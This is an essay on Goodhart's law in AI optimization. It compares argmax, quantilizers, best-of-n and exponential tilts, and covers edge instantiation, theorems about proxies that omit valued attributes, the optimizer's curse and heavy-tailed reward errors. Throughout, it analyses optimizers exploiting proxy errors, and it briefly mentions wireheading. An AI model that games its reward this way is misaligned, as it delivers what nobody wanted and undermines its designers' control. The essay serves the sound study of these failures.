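# Extremal Goodhart effects and edge instantiation: how far they depend on choosing the highest-scoring option

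## Proxies, optimizers and the argument that hard optimization ends badly

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. AI safety researchers took it up because designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so an AI system works toward a score that stands in for it. An old worry in the field is that a capable system that picks the highest-scoring option will end up with something that scores extremely well but that nobody wanted. Real systems, however, seldom compare every option. Some sample, some search a little, and some act on habits from training without searching. How much of the worry applies to them depends on how far the argument relies on the system choosing the highest-scoring option.

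Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates the problem with basketball. A coach who knows only the candidates' heights should prefer taller ones, because height is correlated with ability and directly helps. The rule is already rough at seven feet, because a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse than the league's best player at the time, who was 6′3″. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Choosing by height gives a coach a decent team from a few dozen people, but would select Wadlow from everyone who ever lived.

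The same rise and fall appears when a machine does the choosing. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) generated candidates and kept the one rated highest by a learned verifier, a network that estimates correctness. The winner's true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the verifier's rating of the winners had gone up. With a verifier that executed the candidates, quality rose throughout, reaching 0.83.

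### Terms

The true objective, V, is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it in full. The proxy, U, is the score that the system optimizes instead. It might be the number of software tests passed, or the output of a reward model, which is a network that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. Experimenters often use a stronger scorer, the gold reward, as a substitute for V. For example, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They could then optimize against a small model and score the results with the large one.

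Argmax is the rule that selects the option with the highest U among all the options considered. The reference distribution, π, describes the options as they come before any optimization, such as the outputs of an untuned language model or a record of what people normally do. Optimization pressure is the strength with which selection favours high U. One can measure it by the number of options searched, or by how far the selection rule moves the distribution of outcomes away from π. The usual yardstick for that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

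KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / π(x) )

The divergence is zero when p and π are the same. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If π gives an option a probability of one in a thousand, a rule that always returns that option has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9 nats.

### From a single draw to the maximum

Several selection methods fall between accepting any option and choosing the highest-scoring one, and most have a setting that controls how strongly they favor high scores.

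| Rule | How it selects | What raises the pressure | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | Draws once from π and ignores U | Nothing | 0 |
| Quantilizer | Draws at random from the top fraction q of π, ranked by U | A smaller q | log(1/q) |
| Best-of-n | Draws n times from π and keeps the highest U | A larger n | log n − (n−1)/n |
| Exponential tilt | Reweights every option in π by exp(βU) | A larger β | Grows with β, at a rate that depends on the scores |
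| Argmax | Takes the highest U of all | Nothing; it is the limit | log of 1/π(top option) |

The order from top to bottom is rough, since a severe setting of one rule can move further from the reference distribution than a mild setting of the next. For example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% is 4.6 nats from the reference distribution, while best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from it. The two formulas in the middle assume that no two options tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) gives a case with ties in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws, while the value from the standard formula keeps growing with n.

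The exponential tilt deserves a closer look, because much of the theory of how developers adjust language models after their initial training treats the result as a tilt. With Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the tilted distribution is

p(x) = π(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe it as the unique solution of a simple problem: among all distributions μ, find the one that maximizes

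E_μ[U] − KL(μ‖π) / β

that is, the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the reference distribution. The proof takes one line. Substituting the definition of p shows that this objective equals (log Z − KL(μ‖p)) / β for every μ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best μ is p itself.

At β = 0 the penalty for departing from π is so large that the tilt leaves π unchanged. The penalty shrinks as β grows, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that in the limit the tilt simply maximizes U over the options π can produce. An option with probability zero under π keeps probability zero at every β, so even an infinite tilt does not maximize over every possible option. Aouad and colleagues maximize U within a fixed KL budget K, which is much the same except that K replaces β as the measure of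 optimization pressure.

Sampling directly from a tilt is impractical when the options are all the texts a model could write. Wang and colleagues describe a substitute, soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and picks one of them at random with weights exp(βU). Its distance from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-n approaches a tilt only for large n and under simplifying assumptions.

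A tilt can produce mostly bad outputs well short of the limit where it always picks the highest-scoring option. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a toy case with one good output, whose score and true value are both 0, and a group of bad outputs, whose true value is −1 but whose score is some positive γ. The reference model produces a bad output with a small probability ε. If ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the proxy looks accurate on samples from the reference model, with a mean squared error of only 0.004. After a tilt of strength β, the odds of a bad output are ε·exp(βγ) to 1−ε. The chance of a bad output is 2% at β = 3, about 50% at β = 6.9 and 96% at β = 10. The example favors this result, because every bad output outscores the good one and no output is both good and highly rated.

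### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types, which he and David Manheim later formalized.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for favourable error, so the winner is predictably worse than its score suggests, as with the random seven-footer.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high proxy scores lie in regions where the proxy's usual relation to the true objective no longer holds, as with Wadlow.
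- Causal Goodhart: the proxy and the objective go together without the one producing the other, so pushing on the proxy leaves the objective where it was, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents with goals of their own learn what the proxy is and exploit it, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal Goodhart effects into two types. In the first, the designer's model of the relation between proxy and goal omits terms that are small for ordinary options but large for extreme ones. In the second, the relation itself changes at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds an instrument's design limit and the readings come out too low. In the paper's formal set-up, the person in charge picks a threshold c and permits every state whose proxy score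 is at least c. The extremal effect still appears once c is high enough, even though no one selects the highest-scoring state.

In Garrabrant's mathematical example, selecting harder on a proxy U first raises the true goal V and then lowers it. U and V follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation, with every point outside a large circle around the centre removed as a crude picture of limits on what is possible. A search draws k points and keeps the one with the highest U. As k grows, V at first rises along with U, but the winner eventually approaches the point on the circle with the highest U, where V = 0. For a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius five standard deviations, the average V at a given U climbs to about 2.7 near U = 3.7, a level that roughly one draw in 20,000 exceeds. It then drops to 2.0 at U = 4.5 and to 0.9 at U = 4.9. A search needs about a hundred million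 draws before its winner typically reaches 4.5, so in this example only an enormous search does harm.

Without the circle, each further draw raises the expected V of the winner, and picking the largest U is the best policy available, although the winner's V still falls short of its U. The regressional type by itself therefore gives no reason to optimize less. For that reason a forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, denies that it is an instance of Goodhart's law, since the proxy was already an imperfect guide before selection and is no worse afterwards. The same post objects that the adversarial type is too broad, and that defining some types by statistics and another by agents makes it hard to show that the types exclude one another or cover every case. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already said that the adversarial type needed more work. Their paper also grants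 that the forms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, leave open whether a wirehead, an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal, should count as extremal or causal. They add a rough ordering: as optimization power increases, regressional effects tend to show up first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A designer who tests a system under light optimization pressure may therefore see only the mild failures.

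### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the worry one of its best-known statements. In *Goodhart's Curse* he argues that an agent which neutrally optimizes U, with no ill will toward anyone, will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V, and that a stronger agent will find more of them. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The proxy U matches the true objective V well on ordinary options but imperfectly overall.
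2. The agent selects the argmax of U, the highest-scoring option of all those it can consider.
3. The highest-scoring options lie in extreme regions, far from the ordinary ones.
4. In those regions U no longer tracks V, and V is low.
5. So the agent selects an option that is bad by the designer's own lights.

Argmax appears only in the second premise. The third is about where high scores lie. Its sharpest form is edge instantiation, in which the maximum of an objective tends to be at an extreme that people would not recognize as what they asked for. The fourth is about values and the proxy's errors. Some people hold that value is fragile, meaning that slightly wrong values lead to very bad outcomes under extreme optimization, and they regard the fourth premise as the normal case. But it can fail even for an exact maximizer, as it does in the normal distribution without a circle. Yudkowsky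 raises this case and concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give one set of conditions under which optimizing a proxy ends in catastrophe. Their agent knows its environment and follows exactly the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the value of very competently pursuing an arbitrary goal and the higher value of acting with no information. They prove that the agent can stay above this threshold only if the proxy carries a certain minimum of information about the true reward. That minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as the agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any one outcome it aims for. They judge it impractically large for a coding agent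 that runs an enterprise's software. The proof assumes that the true reward of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and a proxy that generalizes across clusters might need far less information.

The same paper then relaxes the second premise. Instead of taking the argmax, the agent tilts away from a baseline of uninformed behaviour, and a parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the baseline, however little information the designer can convey. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, gives no method for finding the right λ, but it shows that the paper's catastrophe theorem does not extend to every weaker form of selection.

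One could replace the second premise with the claim that the agent's selection gives substantial probability to options with extreme proxy scores. Argmax satisfies this whenever the third premise holds, but a single draw from π does not. Whether the rules in between satisfy it depends on quantities one could in principle estimate. In the toy case of the good and bad outputs, bad outputs become as likely as good ones when β reaches about log(1/ε)/γ. This threshold grows only logarithmically as bad outputs become rarer in the reference distribution, so reducing their frequency from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Yudkowsky makes the related point that an agent that improves its policy by following the gradient of an estimated score never lists or compares all its options, yet it still follows the estimate's upward errors.

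*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the intuition behind building agents that optimize less strongly, which is that a system needs more optimization pressure to discover how to game its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers want. The paper nevertheless predicts that restricting an agent's planning and execution in general would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard. If this is right, developers will keep increasing the pressure, and an argument that requires only strong selection would apply to their systems even where an argument that requires an exact maximum would not.

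## Why the highest-scoring option is often an extreme one

The argument that hard optimization ends badly relies on the claim that the highest-scoring options lie far from ordinary ones. Yudkowsky explained why he expects this in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry he last edited in 2016. He thinks it holds for most scoring functions people might write or teach, including ones that seem to rate the intended outcome highly.

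Yudkowsky's main example comes from his reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. He said that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The faces would be tiny because the agent has limited matter, so it gets the highest count by making each one the smallest object that still registers as a smile. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary ambiguity. If many things counted as smiles and the agent picked one at random, the designer might get an odd one by bad luck, whereas a maximizer systematically picks odd ones.

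In another example, an agent has to fill a cauldron, and each patch the designer tries moves the highest-scoring option to a different extreme. The designer has in mind about four buckets of water, but if the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four and the agent floods the workplace. If the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the agent can build other machines to do the carrying. The designer might instead give a score of 1 to any outcome with at least four buckets in the cauldron and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximizes its expected score can still raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

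A designer could also let the agent accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 instead of maximizing. Flooding the room passes this test as easily as four buckets do, so Yudkowsky is right that the test does not exclude the flood. He argues that the agent could still choose the flood if a single stage of its reasoning optimizes hard, for example a routine that proposes plans and tries to use as little disk space as possible. But he gives no reason to expect such a routine to prefer floods to four buckets, and an agent that chose at random among acceptable plans would flood the room only as often as floods turned up among them.

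Edge instantiation is a special case of two broader ideas. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the term perverse instantiation for when an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal", such as by paralyzing people's facial muscles into constant smiles. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a more specific mistake, in which the designer expects the score to peak around some good options, but a worse option that the designer never imagined scores higher. Edge instantiation adds that these unforeseen options tend to lie at the extremes of the option space.

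Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that "intention" is too vague for Bostrom's definition. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played its 37th move with a probability of one in 10,000. Its designers had not intended that strange move, but it hardly harmed them, because the program was scored on winning by the rules, which was also their aim. Yudkowsky accepts the general point, since he lists the complexity of human values among his premises. If people could write down their values in full, the most extreme strategy by that measure would be what they wanted.

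### Corners and omitted variables

The highest-scoring option is often extreme partly because of simple geometry. Suppose a score is linear, meaning it adds up an option's attributes with fixed weights, and the possible options form a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon. Every point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, and because the score is linear, the point's score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so some corner scores at least as high as every other point. For example, if an option has a hundred attributes that can each range independently from 0 to 1, maximizing a linear score sets every attribute with a nonzero weight to exactly 0 or exactly 1.

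When the set of options has a curved boundary, the highest-scoring option can include a substantial amount of every attribute. Over a disc of radius 10, for example, the score 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ peaks on the edge at about (8.3, 5.5). Maximizing any score that always rises with more of something uses up whatever is available, and so does maximizing the true objective if people always want more. A maximum on the boundary is therefore worrying only if it gives up something valuable altogether.

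The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Yudkowsky, who cites Russell, gives the example of an agent that reduces human freedom to zero to make people as safe as possible.

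A score that ignores a variable gives no direct reason to push that variable either way. The pressure usually comes from competition for a shared resource, like the matter in the smiley faces. Without competition, every value of the omitted variable is equally good by the score, and its final value depends on how the agent breaks ties. An omitted variable can also help the measured one. If an employer rewards only output, and output is the product of hours worked and hours rested, the best way to divide ten hours is five of work and five of rest. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum reply to Russell, also doubts that his remark is obviously true. The remark is likely to hold when maximizing the measured variables takes them to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold if those variables need only reach plausible values.

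### Ten hours, two activities

Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two activities, x₁ and x₂, and the true value of a division is V = ln x₁ + ln x₂. Each activity has diminishing returns, and neglecting either one completely is infinitely bad. The best division is five hours each, with V = ln 25, or 3.219. The table shows the result of choosing the highest-scoring division under each of several proxies.

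| Proxy U | Division with the highest U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (10, 0) | −∞ |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ | (10, 0) | −∞ |
| 0.9 ln x₁ + 0.1 ln x₂ | (9, 1) | 2.197 |
| 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂ | (6, 4) | 3.178 |
| ln x₁ + ln x₂ | (5, 5) | 3.219 |

Maximizing the proxy that counts only x₁ is ruinous, and giving it diminishing returns would not help, because ln x₁ alone also peaks at ten hours. The proxy 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂ has the wrong weights, but maximizing it loses only 0.041. At its maximum, moving a minute from one activity to the other must leave the score unchanged, so 0.6/x₁ = 0.4/x₂, which gives six hours and four. As x₂ shrinks, each further minute taken from it reduces 0.4 ln x₂ by more, so the maximizer stops well before x₂ reaches zero. Under the linear proxy with the same weights, every hour moved from x₂ to x₁ adds 0.2 to the score, however little of x₂ is left, so the maximizer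 moves all of them.

All five rows use exact argmax, so the selection rule cannot explain the difference between a trivial loss and an infinite one. That difference comes from what the proxy omits and from its shape. The size of the loss at the corner also depends on the true objective. If V were √x₁ + √x₂ instead, the division (10, 0) would be worth 3.16 against a best possible 4.47, a substantial loss but not a ruinous one.

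Weaker selection helps in this example, but a better proxy helps more. Suppose the reference distribution makes every division of the ten hours equally likely, and a quantilizer draws at random from the tenth of divisions with the most x₁. It spends between nine and ten hours on x₁, and its average V is 1.25, compared with minus infinity for the division that maximizes x₁. A division drawn with no selection averages 2.61. The division that exactly maximizes a better proxy, 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂, has a higher V than either average.

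### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, in a broad class of cases, any proxy that leaves out something people value eventually does harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and V is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The model represents limited resources with a cost function that also rises with every attribute and must stay within a fixed budget. Each attribute has a lower bound. The designer can give the agent only a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the agent changes the world gradually, along any path within the budget, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

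Their first theorem proves a precise version of Russell's remark for this model. If the path settles at some state, and the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it counts, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a counted attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the path would not have settled there. The argument assumes that the cost function rises with every attribute, which excludes the case in which rest is omitted but makes work more productive, so that cutting it frees nothing useful.

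Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with every omitted attribute at its minimum need not be bad, so their main theorem adds a condition. For every level u, the set of states that are within the budget and where V is at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Informally, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is over budget or where V is below u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, V ends up at or below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without the condition the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

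Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal value divided by its marginal cost, which is roughly how much people gain from putting slightly more resources into it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and no marginal cost falls below some positive floor. Early trades may be worthwhile, but each one adds less of what people want than the last, while the omitted attributes keep falling.

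The theorem covers every procedure that eventually pushes the proxy to its limit, including a slow climb, so the agent in this model never has to compare all its options to find the exact argmax. The theorem does not cover an agent that stops partway, and it does not estimate how far the agent can push the proxy before V starts to fall.

Their example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of the four cannot exceed 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, V rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The amount of harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none can fall below zero, then at the proxy's maximum the two measured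 attributes are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, so V is 14.1 against a best possible 20. A system that started at 5 on every attribute would end up with a lower V, but one that started at 3 on every attribute, with a total of 12, would end up with a higher one.

### Neth's criticism

The philosopher Sven Neth makes this dependence on lower bounds one of his main objections in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). His example has two features, such as happiness and beauty, with V = x + y, a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither feature below zero. The proxy counts only x. It is highest at about (4.25, 0), where V is about 4.25, while the best possible V is about 6.64. Moving to the proxy's maximum lowers V from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine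 whether maximizing the proxy lowers or raises V.

Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every V that has a lower limit. He passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps the ranking of states but never falls below zero. Maximizing the proxy still leads to the same lopsided state, but the condition fails. If u is below V's lower limit, every feasible state is worth at least u, however low an attribute falls. The condition therefore depends on how the value scale is numbered, even when the ranking of states is the same, so it does not isolate what goes wrong.

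He proposes two replacements, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest V leave at least one omitted feature above its minimum, which implies that the proxy's maximum is never the true optimum. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the current state. This implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3) and fails for the start at (2, 2), as it should.

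Neth notes that the model is also limited to "subset proxies", which depend on some of the attributes people value and ignore the rest. Other proxies count every attribute but are too simple, as when someone adds up two attributes without knowing how much each matters. Still others measure something people do not value but that is correlated with what they do value. He still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, because designers often cannot measure everything that matters. He also points out that the first theorem covers correlated proxies, since its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it counts.

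This leaves proxies that count every attribute but weigh some wrongly. The proxy 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂ does almost no damage, although *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that others of this type can be catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result therefore doesn't prove that every imperfect proxy fails under optimization pressure. This matters for current AI because a reward model that takes a whole answer as input doesn't omit attributes the way a hand-written formula does, but it may give an attribute so little weight that the effect is nearly the same. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on the two logarithms, maximizing the proxy leaves x₂ six minutes out of ten hours, and V falls to −0.01.

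The two papers make a good case that optimizing hard for a proxy will sacrifice the omitted attributes that compete with it for resources. The harm depends on what people lose when an omitted attribute reaches its minimum, and Neth's balance conditions are the better guide to this. But to use them, a designer must know something about the omitted attributes, and designers usually lack that knowledge.

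### When the maximum is harmless

A maximum is interior here if it leaves no valued attribute at its minimum, even when it uses the whole budget. When attributes compete for one budget, the maximum is interior if the proxy counts every attribute people care about and if, as any attribute gets scarce, adding to it comes to raise the proxy score more per unit of budget than adding to the others. The logarithm meets the second condition because its slope grows without limit near zero.

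An interior maximum can still be in the wrong place. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when V has diminishing returns and marginal costs do not fall, the best state is the one where every attribute has the same sensitivity. The proxy's maximum equalizes the proxy's sensitivities, so it lies near the best state if the proxy gets the relative importance of the attributes about right. In the ten-hour example, a weight of w on ln x₁ and 1 − w on ln x₂ gives a loss of −ln(4w(1 − w)). Near the correct weight of one half, this is roughly 4(w − ½)², so doubling the error in the weight roughly quadruples the loss. The loss is 0.041 for an error of 0.1, 0.174 for an error of 0.2 and 1.02 for an error of 0.4.

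A maximum at a corner can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the true objective is V = x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. Maximizing the proxy puts the whole budget into y, which also maximizes V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy matches V while those attributes keep their current values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in V. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange without a list of the attributes to protect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that optimizing a proxy is not always harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

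An agent's feasible choices can change as it becomes more capable. In Yudkowsky's example, a system learns to value smiles when it can only produce them in ways that make people happy. Its highest-scoring option is then an ordinary one, and testing reveals no problem. If the system later becomes able to rearrange matter at the molecular level, the same score has a different maximum. An interior maximum over today's options therefore doesn't guarantee one over tomorrow's, unless the proxy also counts whatever the new options would sacrifice. A learned score, unlike the proxies in these examples, also contains errors that vary between options, and these can make a bad option score highest even when the score omits nothing.

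## How choosing the top score also chooses the largest errors

Suppose that U = V + X, where U is an option's score, V is its true value and X is random error that averages zero for every option. The highest-scoring option will still be worth less than its score on average, because of the regressional Goodhart effect. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this shortfall its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for analysts who rank projects by estimated value. When these analysts choose the project that looks best, it disappoints them on average, even though none of their estimates was biased.

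Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had exaggerated how fast it shrinks. If the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

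### A thousand options with normal errors

Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. The two parts contribute equally to the variance of U, so on average a given score consists half of value and half of error:

E[V | U] = U · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = U/2

Suppose each option's score U is its true value V plus an independent error, where V and the error are both standard normal. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 4.58, of which about 2.29 is true value and the rest is error. Choosing by V directly would give an average true value of 3.24.

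| Options searched | Winner's average U | Winner's average V | Average V of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As in Garrabrant's normal distribution without the circle, V keeps rising as the search grows. At every search size, the highest-scoring option has 71% of the value of the best option, and 0.71 is also the correlation between U and V. Weaker selection does not improve the ratio of value to error. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% gets an average U of 3.77 and an average V of 1.88, so V is again half of U.

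In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong option. In the example with 1,000 options, the winner's score is 2.29 above the winner's true value and 1.34 above the best option's true value. The difference, 0.95, is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), likewise says the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision.

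Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to replace each score with the expected value of V given that score. In the example this halves every score, which removes the disappointment and leaves the choice unchanged. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected V of 1.5, while one that scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected V of only 0.8. An agent that takes the exact argmax of the corrected scores is not disappointed on average if it has the right prior and error sizes, which people have to estimate in practice. Berman and colleagues found no correction that worked best across their simulated experiments. Leaving the estimates alone did best when the treatments differed a lot. When the treatments were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which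 chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another.

### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose one in a thousand options in the example is hard to judge, with an error of standard deviation 10 instead of 1. Errors still average zero and are independent of V. Among options that score 5, the average V is 2.35. It falls to 1.56 at a score of 6 and 0.08 at a score of 8, because nearly every option that scores 8 is hard to judge. The highest-scoring of 100 options has an average V of about 1.7, hardly less than before. The highest-scoring of 100,000 has an average V of about 0.25, compared with about 3.1 without the hard-to-judge options.

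An agent could avoid favoring the options with the largest errors and still use argmax, as long as it didn't apply argmax to the raw score. If it knew the overall distribution of errors, it would prefer an option that scores 5 to one that scores 8, even without knowing which options were hard to judge.

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, work out when this kind of collapse is permanent. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, as with power laws and the log-normal distribution. They prove that if V and X are independent, X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, then the expected V of options with U above a threshold t falls back to the ordinary average of V as t rises.

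The theorem depends on how a large sum is likely to arise. If value and error are both standard normal, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from 5 and 5 as from 0 and 10, so a high score reflects a good deal of both. If both have densities that fall as the fourth power, a total of 10 is about 60 times as likely to come from 1 and 9 as from 5 and 5. A very high score then almost always comes from one extreme part, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail. The proof uses the fact that a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. Whether an option has a V of 0 or 2, it needs an error of about t to pass the threshold, and the chance of such an error is almost the same in both cases. The threshold therefore hardly changes the distribution of ordinary values of V. Kwa and Thomas then show that extreme values of V are too rare to affect the average. They need the linear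 factor for this step, because a rare but enormous V could otherwise pull the average up.

They also prove a converse. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, as a normal tail is, and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without bound as the threshold rises. An exponential error lies on the border between the two cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with such an error, and a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected V rises with the threshold and then levels off. If the errors average 0.1, it levels off at 0.90.

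| Error X | True value V | Expected V as the threshold on U rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Any distribution with no upper limit | Grows without limit |
| Exponential | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then stays level |
| Power law | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the error | Grows without limit |

These results are about limits, which a real search may never approach. In the example with one hard-to-judge option in a thousand, the error technically has a normal tail, so by the converse the expected value of V must eventually recover as the score rises. But it gets back to 2.35 only at a score of about 240, which no feasible search would find.

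El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest U is close to zero, and strong when it is negative. By this definition even normal errors produce a very weak Goodhart effect, although more selection keeps helping. The correlation fades in that case mainly because the options that pass a strict threshold all have similar scores. Power-law errors can produce a negative correlation, which is more worrying. An option with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have the higher scores.

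For power-law errors and a bounded V, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between U and V before selection. By this estimate, avoiding that requires keeping at least the top 49% of options when ρ = 0.9 and at least the top 14% when ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. These limits apply only to that family of distributions. When V also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the strong effect appeared only at about the top one in four million, whereas the formula predicts one in 256.

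They also ran numerical computations for log-normal errors and found that V rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, Kwa and Thomas's theorem implies that the expected V eventually returns to its average, because V is bounded in this case and the errors are subexponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models for language models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, which is common in other fields, and prove that a KL penalty would not reliably prevent the collapse in that case. Heavy tails are hard to rule out by testing, because measuring an error that occurs once in a million options requires learning the true value of about a million options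 or finding a cleverer way to search for the errors.

### When bad options are harder to judge

If the errors are independent of V, selecting for high U gives an average V at least as high as picking at random. Kwa and Thomas prove this by first fixing the error at x. Requiring U to be at least t then means requiring V to be at least t − x, which cannot lower the average of V. Averaging over all possible errors gives the result. So by "catastrophic" they mean no better than the reference distribution.

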